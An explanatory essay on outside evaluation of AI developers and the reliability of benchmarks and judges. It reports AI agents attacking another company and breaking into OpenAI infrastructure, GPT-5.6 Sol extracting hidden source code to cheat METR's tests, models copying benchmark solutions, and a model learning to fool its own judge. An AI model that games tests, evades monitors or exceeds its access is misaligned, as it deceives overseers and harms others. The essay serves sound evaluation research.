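Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

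The public will learn less, and the ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter a lot. OpenAI had never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found something alarming in a similar model, the committee would hear of it but the public would not.

OpenAI's other two agreements are quite different from each other. Under one, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It recently worked with OpenAI on a stress test of the company's monitors for misbehaviour, and will probably assess those monitors too.

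Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz reasonably thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting for the developer than to an outside check.

### The critics and OpenAI's replies

The strongest complaints about the November programme concern access to people. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. She says none can read OpenAI's Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

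Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI has to approve employees before they can talk freely with the evaluators. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. So an employee who is worried about a project cannot tell Apollo about it in confidence, which may discourage the employees with the most to say.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule has a reasonable case behind it, since an employee may be mistaken and a stray remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. But it lets OpenAI stop Apollo from publishing a true statement that Apollo can't otherwise prove. In that case Apollo can at least tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

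Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate and gives each of them different terms. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's study will be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. Redaction is harder to criticise, because a company does have secrets to protect. But the same information can be both a trade secret and important evidence of risk, a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters. Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing text included such evidence.

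OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the evaluators have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

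These replies are a fair defence of a pilot. A narrow study can still be good, and Apollo needs training records more than it needs everyone's Slack messages. But the replies don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

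Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the dangers of self-policing. He helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he is not a neutral observer.

In defending its evaluation programme, OpenAI responds to the charge that it has broken a promise, but it doesn't explain why the three employees lost their jobs. Boise State Public Radio reports the employees' concerns but not the company's reasons for dismissing them. The order of events alone isn't enough to show that OpenAI dismissed anyone for supporting outside evaluation.

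Even so, the dismissals could affect evaluators, whatever the reason for them. An outside team depends on insiders who know what data exist and are willing to look for them. When such a person leaves, the team may lose months of shared knowledge. Other employees may also become more careful about what they tell outsiders, especially if their employer has to know about the conversation.

### The same questions at Anthropic

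Anthropic's terms with METR are better on most of these points. Anthropic's staff can share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. METR can publish its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices without asking permission. If METR thinks a redaction was unjustified, it can say so publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

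But Anthropic still chose its evaluator, and it supplies the computers, offices and internal tools. It also negotiated the terms, and METR could lose in a later negotiation what it gained in this one. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, although one of its sources said Anthropic later became more open.

Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have METR's right to publish. CNA describes three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. Only METR is in the third. A favourable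 review from SecureBio would be weaker evidence than one from METR, even if both did equally careful work, because readers would not know whether Anthropic would have let SecureBio publish an unfavourable one.

Anthropic also withholds details of its model architecture, since the evaluators may work for its competitors too. According to Clubic, Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. That is understandable, but it leaves Anthropic to judge whether METR needs the information. The METR team also works in isolation, and even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its material. This protects secrets, but it means few people could notice the team's mistakes.

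The size of the job is another concern. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of examiners, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is much more enthusiastic and hopes other developers will copy the arrangement. Both could be right. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but nobody should be reassured if they report nothing about the rest. The scheme also differs from banking supervision in that Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily,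 whereas a bank can't choose its regulator.

### Which findings to trust

Some findings are credible even when the evaluator depends on the developer. A company can withhold an embarrassing record more easily than it can invent one, and it usually has no reason to invent one. So when outsiders report that they saw 700 agents attack another company, readers have good reason to believe that the attack happened and was at least roughly that large.

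A finding that nothing was wrong is more fragile, because it depends on what the evaluators could see. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent successfully erased its own earlier records, but say they can't rule it out. Agents broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure after the period the review covered.

Findings that damage a developer also need some caution. A story about brilliant, well-organised rogue agents embarrasses the developer, but it also advertises how capable its models are. Wijk and colleagues worry that their AI analysts may have made the agents seem more impressive than they were.

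Evaluations are much more informative when evaluators choose their own samples. Suppose the laboratory draws 150,000 of Mender's two million logs at random and finds no deletions. If the true rate were one in 50,000, the sample would contain three on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 5 per cent. Finding none is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. If the company picks the 150,000 logs, the same result is very weak evidence.

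The Hugging Face review included a check of this kind. The researchers took 100 random messages from the agents' board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. If one message in twenty had come from agents missing from the transcripts, the sample would have included about five such messages. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of activity on the board. However, OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the board, so the check could not reveal anything missing from both the board and the transcripts. The researchers also relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction.

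Readers should also trust a report's specific facts more than the general impression it gives. OpenAI's comments led to changes in emphasis and tone, which can make an incident seem more or less alarming even when the numbers stay the same.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can allow for most of these problems if they know about them, and some evaluators already disclose much of what readers need. In its review of a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, which included internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. When METR (2026) reviewed part of a later Anthropic risk report, it published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the process and the differences between the two reviews. Transluce has promised to report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined,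 and how this affected its conclusions.

A report on an outside evaluation should therefore tell readers:

- who chose the evaluators, and what money, shares, free services or prospects of future work connect them to the developer;
- who proposed the questions, and which ones the developer ruled out;
- what data the evaluators requested and received, who selected the data, and how long they had to study them;
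- which employees they spoke to, who approved those employees, and whether the employer could learn what they said;
- what the developer removed or asked them to change, and whether it made a difference to the conclusions;
- which conclusions the evaluators checked for themselves and which rest on the developer's word.

Readers will need the last item most often, and it has to appear beside each conclusion, because a general warning at the front won't tell them which claims to doubt. Suppose the laboratory reports that it found no deletions in 150,000 randomly drawn logs, but that the company excluded all repairs to payment software. Most customers could take some comfort from the result, but a bank would know that nobody had checked the repairs it cares about.

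## How evaluators get things wrong

An evaluator can have full access and no ties to the developer and still give the wrong verdict. The harm from its mistakes depends largely on whether they are random or systematic.

Random errors vary from case to case without a pattern. Suppose an AI judge gives each of 600 repairs by Mender a mark out of ten, and each mark is typically two points off, as often too high as too low. Most of the errors cancel, so the average mark will typically be wrong by only about 0.08 of a point (2 ÷ √600). Systematic errors go in the same direction whenever the same conditions recur. If the judge adds half a point to every long repair, and Mender 5 writes only long ones, Mender 5's average will be half a point too high however many repairs the judge marks.

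Random mistakes are less likely to cancel out when the verdict is pass or fail. Mender 5 succeeded in 408 of its 600 trials. A grader that gets one verdict in ten wrong at random would fail about 41 of those successes but pass only about 19 of the 192 failures, so the score would fall from 68 to about 64 per cent. Mender 4's score would fall less, from 61 to 59, so the gap between the two versions would shrink.

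### Tests that reject right answers

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was for a time the standard measure of progress in AI coding. Each task comes from a bug that the maintainers of an open-source project have already fixed. The model gets the bug report and the old code, and its fix has to pass tests that it can't see. The maintainers wrote many of those tests to check their own fix, so a correct fix that differs from theirs can fail.

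OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. One task is to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of note in the code. The maintainers' fix added a function called "get_annotation", which the tests load by name, although the task description never mentions it. If a correct repair uses any other name, the tests crash before they check anything. In the other task, the tests check for three faults that the maintainers fixed at once, but the task description covers only one of them.

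OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of those it audited. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16 per cent of the whole set, and the audit didn't cover the other 362. It was also unlikely to find tests that are too lax. Such tests let wrong repairs pass, so models usually succeed on them and they would rarely be in the sample.

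An overly strict test can also favour a model that has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model's reasoning recalled the release notes that introduced it. A competent programmer who had never read those notes would fail the same test.

OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. This time the faults included lax tests, which OpenAI's AI-assisted review found in 4.1 per cent of the tasks and its human reviewers found in 9.4 per cent.

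The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70 per cent, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lax tests probably account for some of those passes, and copying may account for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

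### How far to trust these audits

In both cases OpenAI was auditing a test that graded its own models, so it had a motive to look mainly for faults that lowered their scores. The first audit started from the failures of an OpenAI model. In the second, the investigating agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they may interpret a task's reasonable requirements as the tested models do.

Other facts count in OpenAI's favour. It had created SWE-bench Verified and publicly recommended SWE-bench Pro, so both findings were embarrassing. Its human reviewers were harsher on SWE-bench Pro than its agents. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reports a separate outside audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. That figure excludes lax tests, which make a task too easy, so it is roughly consistent with OpenAI's 30 per cent.

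The individual examples are the most reliable evidence, because anyone can check them by running the public code. The claim that a substantial share of both benchmarks is broken is also well supported, though the exact percentages are less certain. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered mainly tasks that models had failed, so it can't show what any model would have scored on a sound version.

### A wrong answer key

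FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but at release Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, estimated that 7 per cent of them had errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the share with known, uncorrected errors at 2 per cent and assumed an error rate of 10 per cent to be cautious.

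The true figure was much higher. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flags, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, as the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records. Together these make up 42 per cent of the original 350. (OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, but Epoch announced and published the corrections.)

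The 2025 study illustrates an error that repetition can't remove. Epoch ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times, then tried ten that no model had solved another 100 times each, without success. These failures rule out ordinary bad luck, but they don't show whether a problem is too hard or its listed answer is wrong, because a wrong listed answer makes every correct solution fail. Epoch estimated that the models of the day could solve less than 70 per cent of the problems, but errors in the answer key may have lowered that figure.

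According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores were higher on the corrected set, but the ranking of models stayed similar. The old scores therefore understated what models could do but were still a fair guide to which model was better. A systematic error can cancel out of a comparison if it affects every system about equally. The error doesn't cancel out when a test rewards memory of a published fix, because some models remember more than others.

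### Human graders

In 2024, three expert engineers independently reviewed each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI kept the ones that passed. In 2026, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI had picked out as suspicious, and the audit rejected about 82 of them as faulty, so the two reviews disagreed on 59 per cent of these problems. The disagreement over all 500 problems would presumably be lower, because the 138 were selected for looking suspicious. The later review was also more sensitive, because one engineer's objection was enough to make another team check the problem.

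For SWE-bench Pro, two separate reviews covered the same 286 suspect tasks. Engineers judged 249 broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken. The two reviews must therefore have disagreed on at least 49 tasks, or 17 per cent. They also differed on what was wrong, and the engineers' labels overlapped the agents' categories in 74 per cent of cases. OpenAI doesn't report how often the five engineers on each task agreed, which would be the best measure of how reliable a single engineer was.

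Evaluators' expectations are one likely source of human error. The engineers saw only tasks that a filter had already flagged, which may have made them more likely to find faults. OpenAI tried to limit this by having them form a view before reading the filter's analysis. The researchers who graded AI-written papers for Kirgis and colleagues had no such safeguard, because they knew that an AI had written the papers.

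The expertise needed to check an answer is often scarce. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist in that branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, so very few people can check a given answer. A mathematician who doesn't specialize in that branch may follow every step and still miss an error.

Grading is also tiring. In a project called First Proof, mathematicians assessed AI systems' answers to ten hard problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that they did this in two days of intensive review, although reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told the magazine that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

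Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* describes how two or three referees gave each answer one of four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Some answers were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain. With only ten problems, one borderline decision moves a system's score by ten percentage points. More referees would reduce the random error, but they wouldn't help if the same polished but wrong argument convinced them all.

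### AI judges

Some AI judges match experts' preferences well but are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B matched experts' preferences between two answers 84 per cent of the time, but scored only 66 per cent on a set of questions with objectively correct answers, where the best judge scored 96. After correcting for chance agreement, Llama ranked fifth on the experts' preferences and twentieth on the questions with correct answers. A judge's good performance on one kind of work is therefore weak evidence that it will judge another kind well.

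A judge has **position bias** if it favours an answer because of where the answer appears. To measure this, researchers show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first position in half of its verdicts. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested differed from half by 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points. The most biased, Qwen 3 8B, therefore chose one position about 69 per cent of the time. Among models released in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 points and GPT-5.4 by 8.3.

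When Qwen 3 8B judged the same pairs again, its reliability was above 0.95, where 1 means perfect agreement with itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash was just as consistent but had a position bias of 12.5 points. Repeating a judgement measures only random error, so a judge that always picked the first answer would appear perfectly consistent.

Small samples create the opposite problem, because chance can look like bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, but a fair coin would split at least that unevenly almost half the time. GPT-4o-mini preferred it on 21 of 29, which is much harder to explain by chance. The size of the bias also depends on the material. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) finds that judges favour the first answer in all five languages it covers, but about three times as strongly in English as in Hindi.

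A judge has length bias if it prefers a longer answer when the extra length adds nothing. Studies of this bias seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (less than 0.011 for every judge). *PRIMEAPE* compares judges with people, and reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more. Two smaller models favoured them by about two points less than people did. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B appear in both studies, so the choice of judges can't explain the whole difference. The studies also used different answers and measures. A developer can't assume that a judge with little length bias in one study will have little on the developer's own tasks.

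A judge shows self-preference when it rates an answer more highly because its own model wrote it. This is hard to measure because a model's answers may actually be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one.

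On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight favoured their own answers. A little of this gap arises because the other judges push that answer down when they move their own up. If all eight move their own answers up equally, each does so by about 1.07 places (1.22 × 7/8). The gap was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names does not remove it.

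*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers another explanation for part of the apparent self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer, and would then vote for a wrong one regardless of who wrote it. To account for this, the study compared how a judge voted on its own answers with how it voted on another model's. Only 51 per cent of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, although these accounted for most of the measured self-preference.

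Ansari and colleagues can't fully separate the two explanations either, because a model that has learned something false about a drug will both write it and approve it. If the AI judge at Mender's company runs on the same model as Mender, the score will probably be too high under either explanation. The problem can also get worse over time. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's outputs while the model's accuracy on hidden answers stayed the same.

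### The rule behind the score

Even when every verdict is accurate, the evaluator has to decide how to count it. METR (2026) faced this decision when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured in a skilled person's working time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

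| How METR counts a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model and its runs are the same in every row, yet the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure shows how long a task the model completes by permitted means, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as success gives credit for breaking into the test, which is a real but different skill. Leaving those runs out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

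Each confidence interval shows only how much the estimate might vary by chance under a single rule. More tasks would narrow the intervals, but the estimate would still depend on the choice of rule. The figures also depend on how well METR detected cheating, since a run with undetected cheating counts as an ordinary success under all three rules.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Quoting "11 hours" or "270 hours" without the rule leaves out the main reason for the number.

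The same choice could affect whether Mender 5 appears to be an improvement. Suppose it passed 30 of its 408 successful trials by altering the tests, which Mender 4 never did. Mender 5 then scores 68 per cent if the company counts those trials as successes, 66 per cent if it leaves them out and 63 per cent if it counts them as failures. Its lead over Mender 4 is seven, five or two points, and a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. The company should choose the rule before it sees the results, and publish it beside the score.

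## How to test an evaluator

To learn how often an evaluator is wrong, testers have to compare its verdicts with more reliable ones from another source. They can collect cases with known answers, plant faults in the material it ordinarily evaluates, or have a better evaluator re-grade some of its finished verdicts. Each method finds errors that the others miss.

### Cases with known answers

A known-answer test uses a fixed reference, a set of cases with known answers that nobody changes from one test to the next. For Mender's AI judge, the company might collect 200 old repairs, of which 120 work and 80 don't. The judge grades all 200 without seeing the answers, and the company works out two figures:

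- the true-pass rate is the share of working repairs that the judge passes;
- the false-pass rate is the share of faulty repairs that it passes.

If the judge passes 108 of the 120 working repairs and 8 of the 80 faulty ones, its true-pass rate is 90 per cent and its false-pass rate is 10 per cent. It agrees with the reference on 180 of the 200 cases. A second judge that passes all 120 working repairs and 20 of the faulty ones also agrees on 180, but all 20 of its errors are false passes. The first judge would give a system that is right 90 per cent of the time a score of 82 per cent. The second would give a system that is right 40 per cent of the time a score of 55 per cent.

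A single agreement figure doesn't guarantee that a judge will score or rank systems correctly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with 90 per cent agreement can misstate a system's score by up to ten points in either direction. Such a judge could therefore rank two systems in the wrong order unless their true scores differ by more than 20 points. They also replaced the answer key of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79 per cent of the questions right. This badly distorted the ranking of the ten best models, because a model that is better than the judge loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

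The reference used to test an evaluator must be built carefully. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI builds one to test a judge of AI answers about the news. Senior experts explain how they assess particular answers, and the company turns their reasoning into written standards. Other experts use the standards to label a varied set of answers, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. The standards then stay fixed, so engineers can bring the judge and the experts' labels into agreement only by changing the judge.

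Forum AI is describing its own product, so its claims about how well its judges perform need an outside check. But any test that compares a judge's verdicts with those of experts will count some reasonable verdicts as mistakes if the experts disagree with each other. Forum AI reports that when experts rated whether answers were neutral, their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

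Shortcuts in labelling make this worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests judges of code quality on 54 cases. People scored only 15 of the cases, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39. High agreement with these labels would partly reflect agreement between two models, which the paper calls a real weakness.

The number of faulty repairs in the test also matters. With 8 passes out of 80 faulty repairs, the judge's false-pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 19 per cent. The company would need several hundred faulty repairs to estimate the rate to within three percentage points.

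The main weakness of a known-answer test is that it covers only the kinds of case somebody put into it. Mender's old repairs came from earlier versions, and Mender 5 may make new mistakes that the judge has never been tested on. A public reference may also have been in a judge's training data, in which case a good result could come from memory.

### Planted faults

People may take more care if they know they are being checked. To find out how an evaluator normally performs, the company can break some working repairs in known ways and mix them with the real ones without telling the evaluator. A blind auditing exercise applies this idea to a whole AI system. One team gives a model a hidden fault, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

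Suppose the company plants 20 faulty repairs and its reviewers catch 15. They also find 30 genuine faults in the same batch. If they catch genuine faults at the same rate, the batch contained about 40 genuine faults (30 ÷ 0.75), and the reviewers missed about ten. That estimate is probably too low, because people can plant only the faults they can think of, and the faults nobody thought of may be harder to find.

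Catching all 20 planted faults leaves some doubt about the reviewers, because reviewers who catch 86 per cent of faults in the long run have a 5 per cent chance of doing so. The test also has to measure how many sound repairs the reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted fault.

Planted faults test the whole procedure. Mender's judge could spot a fault, but the evaluation harness could lose the verdict before it reaches the report. A known-answer test of the judge alone would not reveal this. But somebody has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove every one before it reaches a customer.

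The company could also test whether the evaluator reports a difference that doesn't exist, by submitting Mender 4 twice and labeling the second copy "Mender 5". If the evaluator repeatedly finds the second copy better, it is responding to the label or the order. Chen and colleagues recorded a related test, which they call a null control, in only 17 of 90 studies of AI systems that improve themselves. In a null control, the improvement process runs on shuffled feedback or on changes that can't help, so any gain it reports is false.

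### Re-grading a random sample

Known answers and planted faults test for errors that somebody expected. To find unexpected errors, the company can draw a random sample of its judge's verdicts and ask a better evaluator to grade those cases again without seeing the originals. The sample has to be random, or it may miss whole kinds of error, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified probably missed lax tests.

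Chen and colleagues tested their own work in this way. They had used an AI assistant to read 114 studies of self-improving systems and record what evidence each one reported. A human coder then did the same for a random sample of 30 studies, without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 entries. A third reader settled each disagreement from the full text. This reader saw both answers, in an order shuffled for each study, but did not know which came from the human. The third reader sided with the human 174 times and with the AI-assisted coding three times.

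By this standard, the AI-assisted coding was right on 81 per cent of the 900 entries. The true figure may be lower, because the third reader didn't examine the 723 entries on which the two codings agreed, and they may both have been wrong on some of those. One person also settled every dispute, so the final answers depend on how that person read the rules.

An error rate of 19 per cent would do limited harm to the totals if the errors were random and cancelled out. They didn't. One of the 30 studies later turned out to be ineligible, and these are some of the results for the other 29:

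| What the coding recorded | AI-assisted coding | After the third reader |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on tasks never used to choose between versions | 66% | 41% |
| Independent tests across several rounds | 24% | 45% |
| A null control | 7% | 28% |
| Claims broader than the tests | 17% | 55% |

The AI-assisted coding was too lenient about the most important kind of test, missed most of the null controls and rarely flagged studies whose claims went beyond what they had tested. A known-answer set would have revealed these errors only if someone had thought to include such cases.

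Before the third reader began, Chen and colleagues had used the disagreements to clarify their rules and recoded the affected items in every study, again with AI assistance. Outside the sample, human coders checked only the entries about whether a system's method of improvement had itself improved. Even after the recoding, 64 per cent of the 85 studies outside the sample are recorded as testing on tasks never used for selection, compared with 41 per cent of those in the checked sample. The figure for the full set is therefore probably too high. Re-grading a sample can show that a total is wrong and roughly by how much, but not which of the unchecked verdicts are wrong.

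A random sample is also likely to miss rare errors. If the judge approved two dangerous repairs among Mender 5's 600, a sample of 60 would miss both about 81 per cent of the time. Planted faults are more useful here because the company can plant as many dangerous repairs as it likes.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Once the company knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the judge's scores. The judge passes some of the right answers and some of the wrong ones, so:

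observed rate = true rate × true-pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

Rearranging this gives the correction:

**true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)**

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges and estimates the two error rates from a set of labelled cases.

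Two versions of a system might both be right 50 per cent of the time, and the judge might pass 90 per cent of the right answers from either version. If the second version's wrong answers are more convincing, so that the judge passes 30 per cent of them compared with 10 per cent of the first version's, the second version will have a higher pass rate even though it is no more accurate.

| | First version | Second version |
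|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Observed rate | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% |
| Corrected with each version's own error rates | (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 50% | (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50% |
| Corrected with the first version's error rates | 50% | (0.6 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 62.5% |

The raw scores show a false ten-point improvement. The correction removes it only if the company measures the judge's error rates separately on each version. If the company reuses the first version's error rates to save work, the false improvement grows to 12.5 points.

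This happens because the formula divides by the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate, a difference statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a real judge's performance can vary this much from one system to another. When Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, and the second figure is so uncertain that the judge may have been no better than chance. In mathematics the gap was much smaller, with J at 0.52 and 0.40. Fiedler chose mathematics as a well-behaved case and biology as a bad one, so biology isn't typical. In biology, using one set of error rates for both models produced a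 confident estimate that the better model was worse.

Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each system, with its uncertainty, before relying on any corrected comparison. This removes much of the saving, because the company needs fresh labels for every new version of Mender. A judge's error rates can also vary between kinds of task. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that can account for this by treating groups of answers separately.

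A re-graded random sample allows a simpler correction, which doesn't divide by J. Suppose the judge passes 70 per cent of Mender 5's repairs and 70 per cent of those in the random sample, but experts pass only 60 per cent of the sample. The company subtracts the ten-point difference and reports 60 per cent. With a larger pool of judged repairs, the judge's pass rates for the pool and the sample would differ slightly, and the correction would use that extra information. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version worked much better with poor judges than the formula above.

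### When a second judge repeats the first one's errors

Labels are expensive, so a developer may prefer to add a second AI judge. This helps only to the extent that the two judges' errors are independent. If neither judge can check whether an answer is right, both may rely on whether it looks right and so accept a plausible wrong answer.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the answer key. Zhou then trained the model to prefer answers it had accepted to answers it had rejected, and ran this cycle twice. A separate program compared the answers with the key. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that matched the key stayed at about 20 per cent.

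The model had learned to write wrong answers that its judge would pass. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the judge passed about 96 per cent of right answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 65 to 91 per cent. A developer who corrected the final score with the error rates measured before training would have estimated the share of right answers as (0.938 − 0.651) / (0.964 − 0.651), or about 92 per cent, even though the judge was by then passing wrong answers almost as often as right ones.

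Zhou then gave the same answers to other judges:

| Judge | Wrong answers passed before training | Wrong answers passed after | Right answers passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a larger model of the same family | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must agree | 44% | 55% | 64% |

None of these judges took part in the training, yet all of them passed more wrong answers after it. Gemma comes from a different company but did worse than the larger Qwen model. Llama seems to do best, but it rejects about a third of the right answers.

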